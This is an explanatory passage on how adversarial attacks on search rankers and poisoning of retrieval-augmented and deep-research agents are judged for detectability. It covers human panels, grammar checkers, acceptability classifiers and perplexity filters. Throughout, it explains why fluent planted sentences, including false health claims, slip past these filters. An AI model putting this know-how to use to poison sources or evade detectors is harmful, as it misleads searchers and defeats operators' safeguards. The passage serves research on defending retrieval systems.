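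An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption. The researcher decides in advance how large a gap would matter, say ten points, then assumes that the gap is at least that large and asks whether the data can rule it out. For an attacker only one direction counts, because altered texts that look better than originals are no problem. Applying a ten-point limit to the published scores, with 95% confidence and the correction for repeated labels, gives these results:

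- PRADA on long documents passes. Wu and colleagues' 1,080 judgements of each kind put the loss at no more than about six points.
- IDEM with 100 candidate sentences passes, with a loss of at most about five points.
- IDEM with 500 candidate sentences, the stronger attack, fails. Its loss could be as large as 21 points.

Annotators in Bigdeli and colleagues' 2026 study later rated the 500-sentence setting 20 points below the originals, which is within the range that Chen and colleagues' panel could not rule out. PRADA's pass is statistically valid, but it applies to only three labellers who had a very large amount to read, and no calculation can show how closely they read it.

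### A study with 378 readers

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* used a far larger panel of 378 adults, who judged customer and film reviews instead of web pages. Dyrmishi and colleagues recruited 200 of them through the paid survey site Prolific and the rest through LinkedIn and university networks. Of the 16 earlier studies they list, nine used two to ten people and three used none.

Researchers ran nine word-substitution attacks on models that sort reviews into positive and negative. Three use a language model to find words that could fill a gap in the sentence. Three produce successive generations of altered texts and keep the best, and three choose replacements greedily, one word after another. The texts had at most 50 words.

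Each participant first read ten texts one at a time, five altered and five original, never both versions of the same review. For each text they had to:

1. say whether the review was positive or negative;
2. say whether the text respected the rules of grammar;
3. rate the clarity of its meaning from 1 to 4;
4. choose between "written by a human" and "computer-altered", and in the latter case mark the words they thought a program had changed.

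They then saw four more altered texts, learned how many words the attack had changed in each, and tried to find those words. Finally, they compared the four texts with the originals.

Participants suspected 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals. Each figure comes from 1,890 judgements, so the 39-point gap is accurate to within about three points, or slightly more because each person judged ten texts. Participants suspected texts from every attack much more often than the originals, from 46.5% for the least suspicious attack to 68.5% for the most. The attacks also damaged meaning, as participants picked the correct sentiment for 88.8% of originals but only 71.9% of altered texts.

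Participants found 45.3% of the changed words in the altered texts they suspected. Dyrmishi and colleagues summarise this as people detecting almost half of the changes, which is generous because the figure excludes altered texts that participants took for human writing. If participants are counted as finding no changed words in those texts, the share falls to roughly 27%. Participants who knew the number of changed words found 52.4% of them. Picking words at random would have found about a fifth, since the researchers chose texts in which the share of changed words was spread evenly from a few per cent to 40%.

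Participants were much less likely to suspect altered texts whose meaning they found clear. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they rated 1 for clarity ("not clear"), 75.7% of those rated 2, 56.7% of those rated 3 and 25.5% of those rated 4. They therefore suspected altered texts with a very clear meaning about as often as originals.

Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study were probably more suspicious of texts with bad grammar, although the researchers conclude that grammar didn't predict suspicion. Participants suspected 44.6% of the altered texts for which they had answered "yes" to the grammar question and 73.0% of those for which they had answered "no". The researchers take "yes" to mean that the text had errors, and they call the result surprising. But the question in their printed questionnaire is "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "yes" means the grammar is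 fine.

The same correction resolves other oddities in the results. When participants saw the altered texts alone, they seemed to find errors most often in those from an attack called CLARE (53.8%). When they could check which errors the attack had added, they found them least often in CLARE's texts (16.4%). The pattern was reversed for BERT-Attack, with 23.7% alone and 55.4% in comparison. Participants also seemed to report fewer errors as the attacks changed more words. These results make sense if the percentages for texts seen alone are the shares with acceptable grammar. If so, grammar did predict suspicion, though less steeply than clarity.

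The researchers also ran the altered texts through LanguageTool, a free grammar checker that works mainly from rules. It found errors in 17.7% of them, while participants who compared the original and altered versions said the attack had added errors to 40.6%. LanguageTool could also flag the reviewer's own mistakes, which participants had to ignore. That should have raised its figure, but it still flagged less than half as many texts. Participants may have counted wrong words as grammatical errors, which a rule about verb endings won't catch. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that automatic checks can't replace human judges, and this holds whichever reading of the grammar answers is correct.

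People with professional-level English identified altered texts with 64.6% accuracy, compared with 57.0% and 54.8% for the other two groups, native speakers and people with limited English. A panel's results may therefore depend on its members in ways that researchers wouldn't expect when they recruit it.

The study differs from a search setting in several ways. The reviews were about as long as the short passages in MS MARCO, but far shorter than full web pages. All nine attacks replace words, so the results don't show how readers would react to an added sentence. Participants had no query in mind, and they were reading opinions, where one odd adjective can reverse the message. The attacks also changed far more text than a ranking attack does (PRADA changes 4% to 12% of words), and suspicion rose with the share of words changed.

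### Smaller studies of the same kind of attack

Morris and colleagues ran a survey for *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* with ten participants, by Dyrmishi and colleagues' count. The participants read a mix of real film-review sentences and sentences altered by TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms, and told them apart 69.2% of the time. After the researchers tightened the attack's limits on how far a replacement could stray from the original, the judges' accuracy fell to 58.8%, and the attack's success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6%.

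The larger study's figures amount to 69.5% correct calls on its even mix of texts, almost exactly what the ten judges achieved. Small panels can evidently get the right answer when the effect is large. Setting these results beside those for PRADA also suggests why the ranking panels found less:

| Study | Share of words changed | Correct calls |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, PRADA on long documents | 4% | 51.5% |
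| Chen and Bigdeli and colleagues, PRADA on short passages | about 7–12% | 54–62% |
| Morris and colleagues, tightened attack | about 11% | 58.8% |
| Morris and colleagues, TextFooler | about 19% | 69.2% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues, nine attacks | up to 40% | 69.5% |

The studies differ in readers, genre and text length, so the table can't prove that the amount of editing decides the outcome. It is consistent with people noticing more when an attack changes more, and it doesn't support the idea that ranking attacks are especially hard to notice.

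*Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) tests HydraText, an attack that tries to fool the model while changing few words and keeping the meaning close. Five volunteers, all film fans, scored altered reviews from 1 for "machine-generated" to 5 for "human-written", with 3 for "not sure". HydraText averaged 3.59 and its two rivals 3.18 and 2.96. The comparison has no score for untouched reviews and no measure of agreement among the volunteers, so we can't tell whether 3.59 is close to what real reviews would get.

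The sample size is also unclear. The paper gives it as 400 altered texts, but reports that volunteers read 77.78%, 66.67% and 62.96% of the three attacks' texts as having the original sentiment. No whole number of texts out of 400 gives 66.67%, but 21, 18 and 17 texts out of 27 match all three percentages. If the sample was that small, HydraText beat its nearest rival by three texts.

### What a warning does to a reader

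All these readers knew that some texts might be altered. Dyrmishi and colleagues opened their questionnaire by describing computer-altered text as text in which a program had replaced some words with others, but didn't mention synonyms.

A warning can make annotators read more closely, but it can also make them more likely to suspect originals. The share of originals they suspect gives some idea of the size of this second effect. When participants suspect 21.4% of human-written reviews, part of the 60.3% for altered reviews must come from the same general suspicion. Comparing the two rates, as the correct-call figures do, removes much of this effect but not the effect of closer reading.

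The questions also affect what participants notice. Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants judged a text's grammar and clarity before deciding who had produced it, so they had already looked for the faults that a synonym attack leaves behind. Unlike the grammar question, the question about who produced the text had no option for uncertainty, so someone who found a review only slightly strange still had to choose between "written by a human" and "computer-altered". Participants who knew how many words to look for had a higher detection rate, which hints that more information helps people find alterations, though they were reading different texts at that point.

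Results from warned readers are usually a fair upper limit on what ordinary visitors notice. But a bored labeller halfway through a thousand documents may read less carefully than a pregnant woman checking whether she can take a vitamin. She might stop at the word "metallurgical" because she needs to know what is in the tablet.

Measuring what unwarned people notice would require a different experiment. Researchers could give people a question and a page that might answer it, let them finish, and only then ask whether anything about the page had seemed odd. Being asked would alert them to look for oddities, so each person could give only one unwarned judgement. At 350 judgements per condition, comparing one attack with untouched pages would need 700 readers, nearly twice as many as Dyrmishi and colleagues recruited for nine attacks.

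## What does a grammar checker catch?

A grammar checker can process thousands of passages in the time an annotator needs for a few, so papers on ranking attacks often report a checker's results beside those of the human panel. It catches only some of the errors an attack introduces. PRADA's version of the passage on prenatal vitamins, for example, has six changed words. Three break grammar rules that a programmer could write down: "you are took", "certain vitamin" and "will increased". "Vitamins and metallurgical" has an adjective where the sentence needs a noun, which is harder to write a rule for. "Health care purveyor" and "daily admitting requirements" each contain a wrong word but are grammatical, so a program that checks only grammar misses them.

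### Error counts, quality scores and probabilities

Dyrmishi and colleagues checked their altered reviews with LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker. According to *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, it combines thousands of hand-written rules for English with statistics on rare word sequences and a language model that looks for commonly confused words. Each rule describes a faulty pattern, such as a form of "be" followed by a past-tense verb, and the program searches the text for matches. It lists the faults by category, and researchers usually just count them.

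Grammarly is a commercial checker whose maker doesn't publish its method. It counts correctness issues (spelling, grammar and punctuation) and suggestions about problems such as wordy or unclear sentences. It also gives an overall quality score, where higher is better. Chegg Writing, from the education company Chegg, also counts errors.

An acceptability classifier gives the whole text one score and doesn't list its faults. These studies use a version of RoBERTa, a language model closely related to BERT, trained on the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA). CoLA contains about 10,000 sentences from linguistics publications, each labelled as acceptable or unacceptable English. "They drank the pub dry" is acceptable, but "They drank the pub" is not. The classifier returns a probability between 0 and 1 that a text is acceptable, and texts that score below a cut-off chosen by the researcher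 fail. Most of the training sentences are short and complete, unlike a 58-word extract from a web page.

### Results for short passages and long documents

Chen and colleagues ran Grammarly on 100 altered passages per attack for the IDEM paper. Bigdeli and colleagues used Grammarly in the EMPRA study and later switched to LanguageTool in *Led to Mislead*.

| Text | Grammarly: correctness issues per passage (IDEM paper) | Grammarly: quality (IDEM paper) | Grammarly: quality (EMPRA paper) | LanguageTool: errors per passage (*Led to Mislead*) |
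|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 1.80 | 59 | 83.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 rewrites | – | – | 87.0 | – |
| IDEM, 500 candidate sentences | 2.31 | 57 | 80.4 | 2.4 |
| EMPRA | – | – | 79.3 | 4.0 |
| PAT | 2.40 | 52 | 76.8 | 3.4 |
| Query+ | 2.39 | 49 | 74.9 | – |
| Brittle-BERT | 3.74 | 41 | 71.3 | 5.6 |
| PRADA | 5.51 | 22 | 51.7 | 8.5 |

The two Grammarly studies rank the five attacks they share in the same order of quality, and LanguageTool's counts give the same order for the four attacks it covers. PRADA comes last by a wide margin, adding 3.7 errors to a passage by Grammarly's count and 6.3 by LanguageTool's. This is partly because PRADA picks replacements from a word's nearest neighbours in an embedding space, where words that occur in similar contexts lie close together. "Took" is therefore a near neighbour of "taking", although it doesn't fit the same place in a sentence.

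Brittle-BERT does better than PRADA with both checkers, even though its altered text contains gibberish. A checker counts errors regardless of how strange they look, and a dozen nonsense words in one place can add fewer errors to the count than scattered wrong verb forms.

Liu and colleagues ran Grammarly and Chegg Writing on the longer documents of the RELEVANT study, following *Order-Disorder* (2022), the paper that introduced PAT. Grammarly counted 56 errors for the originals, 97 for PRADA, 73 for RELEVANT's substitutions and 63 for its inserted phrases. Chegg Writing counted 30, 53, 39 and 32. Grammarly found more errors in the originals, but word substitution raised both programs' counts by similar percentages. PRADA raised the count by 73% in Grammarly and 77% in Chegg Writing, and RELEVANT's substitutions raised it by 30% in both.

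These figures can hardly be averages per document, although Liu and colleagues describe them as average numbers of errors. When an attack put five words from the queries at the top of a page, Grammarly's count rose from 56 to 85, and five words can't contain 29 errors. The figures may be totals for a sample of documents, in which case only the proportions are safe to use.

### Scores that nobody can reproduce

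Grammarly gave the original passages a score of 59 in the IDEM paper and 83.2 in the EMPRA paper, although both sets came from the MS MARCO passage collection. Passages altered by PRADA scored 22 in the first paper and 51.7 in the second. Grammarly may have changed its scoring between the two studies, or the scores may differ because the IDEM paper reports one score for all 100 passages together, while the EMPRA paper may average separate scores. Outsiders can't settle the question because they have no access to old versions of the program.

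Grammarly discontinued its software development kit, which let other programs call the checker, on 10 January 2024, so Bigdeli and colleagues submitted their texts through the website instead. A researcher who repeats the test today will get scores from the current version of Grammarly. Scores within one paper can therefore be compared with each other, but a new attack's score can't be compared with an old paper's baseline.

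LanguageTool is better in this respect because anyone can install a particular version and rerun it. In *Led to Mislead*, though, Bigdeli and colleagues used LanguageTool's online service, whose rules can also change. They checked only a sample of the passages because of the service's usage limits and costs.

### Errors that were already there

Both checkers find about two errors per passage in the original text. Of the 2.31 errors per passage that Grammarly finds in IDEM's altered text, about 1.8 were therefore already in the originals, and only the remaining half an error measures the attack's effect.

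*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* compares each altered text with its original. LanguageTool found more errors in the altered version for 50% of the texts changed by TextFooler and 32% of those changed by GeneticAttack, another word-substitution attack. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) applies the same test to reviews in which paid online workers had replaced words to fool a classifier. Their substitutions added errors to 34.7% of the texts, a slightly larger share than GeneticAttack's. An increase in errors is therefore a sign that someone swapped words, but it doesn't show that a program did it.

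Text preparation can also distort the error count. The reviews were entirely in lower case, so the researchers had to turn off LanguageTool's capitalization checks, which would have flagged every sentence even before any attack.

A search engine that holds no earlier copy of a page can't subtract the errors that were there before the alteration. It might do better to look at the kinds of error than to count them all. In the *Reevaluating* study, six of LanguageTool's categories appeared at least ten times as often in altered texts as in the originals. People leave out commas and misspell words, but they seldom write "you are took". A filter for such rare mistakes would give better grounds for suspicion than a total that includes ordinary carelessness. It would still miss substitutions that happen to fit the grammar, and the readers in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* reported added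 errors far more often than LanguageTool found any.

Some altered texts contain fewer errors than their originals. In the EMPRA paper, GPT-4's rewrites scored 87.0 and the originals 83.2, because a language model that rewrites a whole passage also corrects its mistakes. These corrections also make the rewrites less like the pages they replace.

### What a fluent sentence adds

An insertion attack leaves the old errors in place, so a checker's count can rise only because of the new words. If those words form a correct sentence, the count barely rises. IDEM, an insertion attack, added 0.5 errors per passage according to Grammarly and 0.2 according to LanguageTool. Chen and colleagues conclude that its texts are "more machine-imperceptible" than those of other attacks, but this test used only grammar checkers.

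In a larger test, reported in *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli and colleagues had a language model write sentences to insert into 5,000 passages ranked between 51st and 100th, and kept the most effective version of each. The average acceptability score fell from 0.78 to 0.77, while 62.2% of the passages moved into the top ten. In a second set of 5,000 passages from the bottom of the ranking, the average stayed at 0.72.

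One example, for the query "learn how to fill out income tax return", shows that a sentence can pass an acceptability classifier without telling the reader anything. The classifier gave the original passage, about employees' business expenses, a score of 0.87. IDEM added the circular sentence "Income tax returns are required for receipt of your income tax return," and the score rose to 0.89. EMPRA's version, in which the inserted text ended with the fragment "Learn how to do U.S.", scored 0.70.

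False statements can also pass. In the EMPRA paper, the classifier accepted a passage after IDEM added the claim that children, "not pregnant mothers", cannot take prenatal vitamins. Grammar checkers and acceptability classifiers assess the form of a text, and neither is meant to tell whether a sentence is true or belongs on the page.

### When 22% of originals fail

In the EMPRA study, Bigdeli and colleagues used the acceptability classifier as a detector, treating any text it judged unacceptable as attacked. It wrongly flagged 22% of the original texts. Chen, He and colleagues (2023), in *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval*, tested the same classifier on about 10,000 altered passages and as many originals. With a cut-off of 0.62, it also wrongly flagged 22% of the originals.

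| Text | Flagged in the EMPRA paper | Flagged in the larger test, cut-off 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 22% | 22% |
| Brittle-BERT | 94% | – |
| PRADA | 69% | 83% |
| PAT | 53% | 82% |
| Query+ | 53% | – |
| IDEM | 28% | 39% |
| EMPRA | 28% | – |
| GPT-4 rewrites | 16% | – |

The classifier ranks Brittle-BERT and PRADA in the opposite order from the grammar checkers. It scores the text as a whole, so a line of gibberish at the start affects the score more than several wrong verb forms do.

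Every percentage in the EMPRA column is a multiple of 1/32, so the researchers probably ran the classifier on the 32 passages that the annotators read. If so, it flagged nine of IDEM's passages and seven originals. With only 32 originals, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 39%. The larger test makes the 22% rate more believable. In that test the classifier also flagged 39% of IDEM's passages, so it has some power to detect them. But the test included only altered passages that had risen in the ranking, which may be easier to catch.

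A flag is therefore strong evidence of some attacks and almost worthless for detecting others. Suppose one page in a hundred has been altered with Brittle-BERT. Among 10,000 pages, the classifier would flag 94 of the 100 altered ones and about 2,180 of the 9,900 others, so one flagged page in 24 would be altered. With IDEM, it would be one in 79, hardly better than picking pages at random. The classifier flags GPT-4's rewrites less often than originals, so a flag makes it less likely that a page is a GPT-4 rewrite.

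The false positives also limit what an attacker can claim when a text passes. Bigdeli and colleagues write that more than 70% of the texts from EMPRA, IDEM and GPT-4 sufficiently resemble the originals' content. The classifier can't show this because it never compares a text with its original. A pass means that the English is about as well formed as that of an ordinary web passage, and more than a fifth of ordinary web passages fail.

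Chen and colleagues also measured how much these mistakes would worsen a search engine's rankings. For each query they took 1,000 candidate pages, at most three of them altered, and removed every page that fell below the classifier's cut-off before the neural ranker sorted the rest. They scored the results by mean reciprocal rank. Each query gets 1 if the first relevant page is at the top, 1/2 if it is second and so on, and 0 if the top ten contain none. The measure is the average of these scores over all queries.

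The ranking score was 0.39 without any attack and 0.36 with the altered pages in the list. A filter with a cut-off of 0.67 lowered it further, to 0.30. At that setting the classifier caught 72% of the altered pages, but it also discarded about 260 unaltered pages per query, and a relevant page for roughly one query in four. The cut-off that gave the best rankings was 0.06, which let nearly everything through. It caught about one altered page in 800, and the score stayed at 0.36, the same as with no filter.

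## What does language-model perplexity show, and what does it hide?

Another automatic check uses a language model that has not been trained to tell good English from bad. Given the start of a text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Perplexity is higher when the model gave lower probabilities to the tokens that did come next. Researchers read a low score as a sign of fluent text, and a perplexity filter discards any page that scores above a cut-off.

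### The formula

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token | the tokens before it))

N is the number of tokens and log is the natural logarithm. A token's loss, −log p, is close to 0 when the model gave the token a probability near 1, and it grows as that probability falls. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss.

If a model gives the five words of "It can help you bond" the probabilities 0.05, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.01, their losses are 3.0, 2.3, 2.3, 1.6 and 4.6. The average loss is 2.76, so the perplexity is exp(2.76), or about 16. A model that spread its probability evenly over 16 words at every step would have the same perplexity. Changing "bond" to "bondage" might lower the probability of the last word to 0.00001, which would raise its loss to 11.5, the average loss to 4.14 and the perplexity to 63.

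A low perplexity score means only that the model could predict the words. The formula does not measure whether the text is true, and it does not use the query or an earlier version of the page.

### Average scores for each attack

Chen and colleagues computed perplexity with GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. For each attack, they averaged the scores of 5,000 short passages ranked between 51st and 100th, and of another 5,000 from the very bottom of the ranking. Bigdeli and colleagues later added EMPRA and GPT-4's rewrites.

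| Text | Average perplexity, ranks 51–100 | Average perplexity, bottom of the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 37.3 | 50.5 |
| EMPRA | 34.4 | 47.1 |
| IDEM, 100 candidate sentences | 36.2 | 54.6 |
| Query+ | 45.4 | 67.5 |
| GPT-4 rewrites | 49.0 | 58.7 |
| PAT | 50.9 | 71.4 |
| PRADA | 94.4 | 154.4 |
| Brittle-BERT | 107.9 | 152.5 |

PRADA and Brittle-BERT do badly on perplexity, as they did with the grammar checkers, while IDEM scores about the same as the originals. The two columns also show that perplexity varies among unaltered passages. Originals from the bottom of the ranking average 50.5, about the same as PAT's altered passages from the higher group, so a score of 50 alone doesn't show that a passage was altered.

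### A passage about carrying a baby

Chen and colleagues show what each attack did to a passage that advises parents to carry a baby in a sling or front carrier, because warmth and eye contact help them bond. The passage doesn't answer the query, "what age can you wear baby on back in a carrier?", but IDEM raised it from rank 88 to rank 9.

| Version | Changed or added text | Rank | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
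| Original | – | 88 | 33.9 |
| Query+ | the query, at the start | 2 | 40.4 |
| PAT | "about 30 year old babies can carry baby carriers back to age" | 2 | 52.0 |
| PRADA | "sling ord front carrier", "help you bondage" and others | 27 | 100.8 |
| Brittle-BERT | "pendingerabidheartedivating aged aged 292,oning worn wear" | 2 | 125.0 |
| IDEM | "A child of any age can wear shoes with a sling." | 9 | 33.7 |
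| IDEM | "Most parents wear infant carriers around age 3, 4, and 5." | 1 | 36.5 |
| IDEM | "Wearing your baby on back is always a good idea." | 9 | 29.4 |

(IDEM appears three times because the researchers varied the number of candidate sentences and the model that helped to choose among them.)

For PRADA and Brittle-BERT, perplexity matches how a reader would judge the text. PRADA's few wrong words triple the perplexity, and a reader would also stumble over "help you bondage".

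One of IDEM's sentences shows the limits of perplexity. Adding "Wearing your baby on back is always a good idea" lowers the passage's perplexity to 29.4, so by this measure the altered passage is more fluent than the original. But the passage recommends a front carrier and gives no support for carrying a baby on the back, and "always" implies that age, which the searcher asked about, doesn't matter. Perplexity fell because the new words are easy to predict, as "idea" is after "is always a good". Assuming roughly 61 tokens in the original, the eleven added tokens have an average loss of about 2.6, compared with 3.5 for the rest.

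The sentence about shoes is close to nonsense, but it still slightly lowers the passage's perplexity when it comes second. When IDEM put the same sentence first, the perplexity was 39.1. GPT-2 predicts each word from the words before it, so it can predict "sling" better after a sentence that has already mentioned one.

False statements get the same treatment. IDEM's false claim about prenatal vitamins lowered that passage's perplexity from 19.2 to 18.4 in the EMPRA paper.

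### Length hides an edit

Perplexity is an average, so a few strange tokens affect a short text much more than a long one. Suppose the tokens of a text have an average loss of 3.6, which gives a perplexity of 36.6, and an attacker adds twelve odd tokens with a loss of 9 each. In a passage of 58 tokens, the average loss becomes

(58 × 3.6 + 12 × 9) / 70 = 4.53,

and the perplexity rises to about 92. In a document of 1,129 tokens, it becomes

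(1,129 × 3.6 + 12 × 9) / 1,141 = 3.66,

and the perplexity rises only to about 39. The two lengths are the average word counts of MS MARCO's passages and documents, with each word treated as one token. The same twelve tokens that would give away a short passage are invisible in the score of a long page. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested IDEM only on short passages and that real documents can be much longer.

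A filter can avoid this dilution by sliding a window of, say, 30 tokens along the page and keeping the highest perplexity it finds. When the window covers all twelve odd tokens, its average loss is (18 × 3.6 + 12 × 9) / 30 = 5.76 and its perplexity is 317, however long the page is. Scoring each sentence separately has much the same effect when the attacker has added a whole sentence.

Each extra window adds another chance of a false alarm, though. A page of 1,129 tokens holds about 38 separate 30-token windows. If one ordinary window in a hundred crosses the cut-off, and windows are independent, about 32% of untouched pages will be flagged. To flag only 5% of them, the researcher must set the cut-off so high that only about one ordinary window in 740 crosses it. Leftover menus, part numbers and lists of opening hours would quickly use up that 5%.

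Measuring perplexity in short windows doesn't help detect edits that an attacker scatters over the whole page. PRADA replaces about one word in 25 in a long document, so a 30-token window contains about one changed word, the same proportion as the page. Short windows also don't help detect a fluent sentence. The sentence about wearing a baby on the back was more predictable than the text around it, so its perplexity would be lower than the page's average.

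*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) proposes a related check for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers questions from documents fetched by a search step. The method splits a text into two chunks and flags it if their perplexities differ by an unusual amount, on the reasoning that perplexity varies more within planted text than within ordinary text. If both chunks are garbled, the difference may be small, so the method adds a second test for that case. A page with a legitimate but messy table at the bottom could be wrongly flagged.

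### From averages to detection rates

An attack's average perplexity isn't enough to determine how many of its texts a filter would catch. Perplexity can't fall below 1, but a page of product codes can score in the hundreds or thousands, and a few such pages raise the average far above the typical score.

*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) contains an extreme example of how average perplexity can mislead. It uses Meta's Llama-2-7B to score a collection of passages that answer search questions. The 495 clean passages had an average perplexity of 29.0 (standard deviation 101.1), and the 275 planted ones averaged 12.2 (standard deviation 2.1). Although the clean average is more than twice as high, the AUROC, the chance that a random planted passage looks more suspicious than a random clean one, was 0.548, where 0.5 is guessing. Since the planted passages all score close to 12, roughly half the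 clean passages must score below that, and a few very high scores must raise the clean average to 29.

In their 2023 study of defences against ranking attacks, Chen and colleagues measured detection rates by scoring the passages from their acceptability test with GPT-2. They tried four cut-offs, each tuned for the best accuracy on a different set of training examples.

| Cut-off | Originals wrongly flagged | PRADA caught | PAT caught | IDEM caught |
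|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55.9 | 17% | 70% | 32% | 17% |
| 44.0 | 27% | 76% | 45% | 28% |
| 35.0 | 38% | 82% | 58% | 41% |
| 24.3 | 58% | 89% | 75% | 62% |

Although PRADA's texts have an average perplexity of 94.4, 30% of them do not exceed a cut-off of 55.9. A perplexity filter flags IDEM's passages hardly more often than the originals at any of the four settings. The acceptability classifier did better than the filter on the same passages, especially against PAT.

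Filtering by perplexity also damaged the search results more than filtering by acceptability. A cut-off of 44.0 removed about 260 original pages per query along with one or two altered pages. It discarded a relevant page for about three queries in ten and lowered the ranking score from 0.36 to 0.27. A cut-off of 472 gave the best rankings, but it caught 1.2% of the altered pages and left the score unchanged.

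The choice of cut-off can also make an attack look harder to detect than it is. *Someone Hid It* (2026) reports that its attack raised the perplexity of every document it altered. Most of the altered documents still scored below the 100 highest-scoring of about 50,000 originals, and the paper concludes that perplexity detection doesn't work against the attack. But a filter that removes 100 of 50,000 originals has a false-positive rate of 0.2%. A filter with a 5% rate would remove 2,500 originals, and the paper's comparison doesn't show how many altered documents it would catch.

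### Gibberish that scores well

In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) fixed the share of attacks that a filter must catch and measured how much genuine text it would also discard. A semantic collision is a text unrelated to a query that a model still scores as a close match. The researchers inserted collisions into irrelevant news articles ranked between 900th and 1,000th. They made the collisions in three ways. Aggressive collisions are gibberish, made of words chosen only for their effect on the model. Regularised collisions are also gibberish, but the program favours predictable words and fills part of the text with very common ones. For natural collisions, a language model writes the text word by word while the program steers it towards a high score.

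In the news search experiment, a GPT-2 filter that caught 90% of the aggressive collisions discarded only 0.8% of the real text. Catching 90% of the natural collisions meant discarding 13.7% of the real text, and catching 90% of the regularised ones meant discarding 29.3%. The regularised collisions, which are padded gibberish, were therefore harder to filter out than the ones written to sound natural. One printed example ends with "a" and "to" repeated many times. Any reader would see that something was wrong, but after several repetitions of "to", a language model gives another "to" a high probability.

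The share of genuine text wrongly discarded also varied with the kind of text. For short sentences from a collection of paraphrases, a filter that caught 90% of the natural collisions also discarded 94.9% of the real sentences.

Perplexity also makes keyword stuffing look more natural than it is, because query words become easier for a language model to predict each time they are repeated. *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (Liu, de Rijke and colleagues, 2024) reports GPT-2 perplexity for web documents cut to 512 tokens, with each attack limited to 25 changed words. The original documents averaged 44.2, documents stuffed with query words 59.7, and documents altered by the PRADA attack 113.4. Five annotators ranked the two attacks the other way round, accepting 53% of PRADA's documents as unattacked but only 6% of the stuffed ones.

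### When planted text scores better than human text

Newer tests of perplexity filters come mostly from research on retrieval-augmented generation. Attackers in that research usually plant whole passages instead of editing existing pages, so the results only partly apply to altered pages. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) found that perplexity easily separated real documents from the gibberish produced by HotFlip, the token-swapping method that Brittle-BERT uses, but worked poorly against the paper's own, more fluent attack.

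For passages that a language model wrote, the signal is weak. *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.53 for planted text from GPT-4o and 0.68 for text from Llama. To catch 80% of the Llama text, the filter had to flag 60% of the clean text. (The paper gives the scorer as cl100k_base, which is OpenAI's scheme for splitting text into tokens and can't assign probabilities, so it is unclear which model produced the scores.)

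Planted text sometimes has lower perplexity than clean text, so a filter that flags high perplexity does worse than chance. *ADMIT* (2025), an attack on automated fact-checkers, mixed 100 planted passages with 900 clean ones in each of its test collections and got an AUROC of 0.23 for such a filter. At one cut-off, the filter wrongly flagged more than 60% of the clean passages and still missed more than 80% of the planted ones. Flagging passages below that cut-off instead would catch over 80% of the planted passages and wrongly flag under 40% of the clean ones.

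*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) studied programs that search the web and write reports from what they find, including user posts. The planted snippets had consistently lower perplexity than the users' own writing. The paper tested three detection measures, which were (1) GPT-2 perplexity, (2) the average rank of each token among the model's guesses, and (3) Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two models. All had an AUROC below 0.68. A filter that removed high-perplexity text would tend to remove real users' writing and keep the planted snippets.

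A language model writes by picking tokens it rates as probable, so its output is almost bound to be predictable, especially to the model that wrote it. People's writing is harder to predict because they misspell words, use slang and mention details such as the name of their street.

A filter can also do the reverse and remove text that is too predictable. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) tested this on fake news articles planted to mislead a program that forecasts events. The machine-written articles had a median perplexity of 2.9, against 8.9 for real news. With the cut-off set to flag 5% of real articles, the filter removed every planted article, but that fell to 31% when the researchers made the writing model choose less likely words. Such a filter detects machine writing rather than manipulation, so it would also flag the product descriptions of a shop owner who honestly uses a chatbot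 to write them. Adding one predictable sentence to a page that a person wrote would barely change the page's score.

Machine text doesn't always get a better perplexity score, either. In Bigdeli and colleagues' sample for their quality tests, GPT-4's rewrites had an average perplexity of 53.4, compared with 35.1 for the originals, yet the 2024 annotators gave the rewrites the highest fluency rating of any group. GPT-4 had turned a plain statement that a pregnant woman needs more of certain nutrients into a sentence about "pivotal nutrients" and a "notable escalation". Readers may find such wording stiff, but they recognise it as English, while GPT-2 gives it a low probability because few people write that way. Unusual wording raises perplexity whether it comes from a clumsy attack, a pompous rewrite or a good writer.

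### Which model does the scoring

Most of the ranking papers score text with GPT-2, which is seven years old. Its training data predates the word "Covid", so an honest page about Covid vaccines scores worse than it should, at least until the word has appeared a few times. Scores from different models also aren't comparable. A cut-off of 44 under GPT-2 would pass almost any readable page under a current model, since real news had a median perplexity of 8.9 in *The Corroboration Illusion*.

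A stronger model than GPT-2 should make "help you bondage" stand out more because it predicts ordinary English better, but it also predicts fluent insertions better. *MIRAGE* (2025) scored planted documents with Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model from Alibaba. Documents altered by attacks on individual tokens were still clear outliers, while the paper's own fluent documents had the same distribution of scores as the clean ones. Replacing GPT-2 with a stronger model would therefore probably improve detection of PRADA but do little to detect IDEM.

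A test on MS MARCO might also overstate that improvement. The collection has been public since 2016, and a current model may well have been trained on its passages. If so, the model would predict the originals almost word for word, and any edit would sharply raise its loss. A page that went online last week would not be in the training data, so the same edit would be harder to distinguish from the owner's ordinary prose.

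## Does the altered page still say the same thing and deserve the same rank?

A fluent sentence that gives bad advice can pass a grammar checker and lower a page's perplexity, because neither test compares the altered page with the original. Researchers compare the two versions with a semantic similarity score or by asking people whether the meaning has changed. Relevance needs a separate check, because an edit can also make a page more useful to the searcher.

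### How a similarity score works

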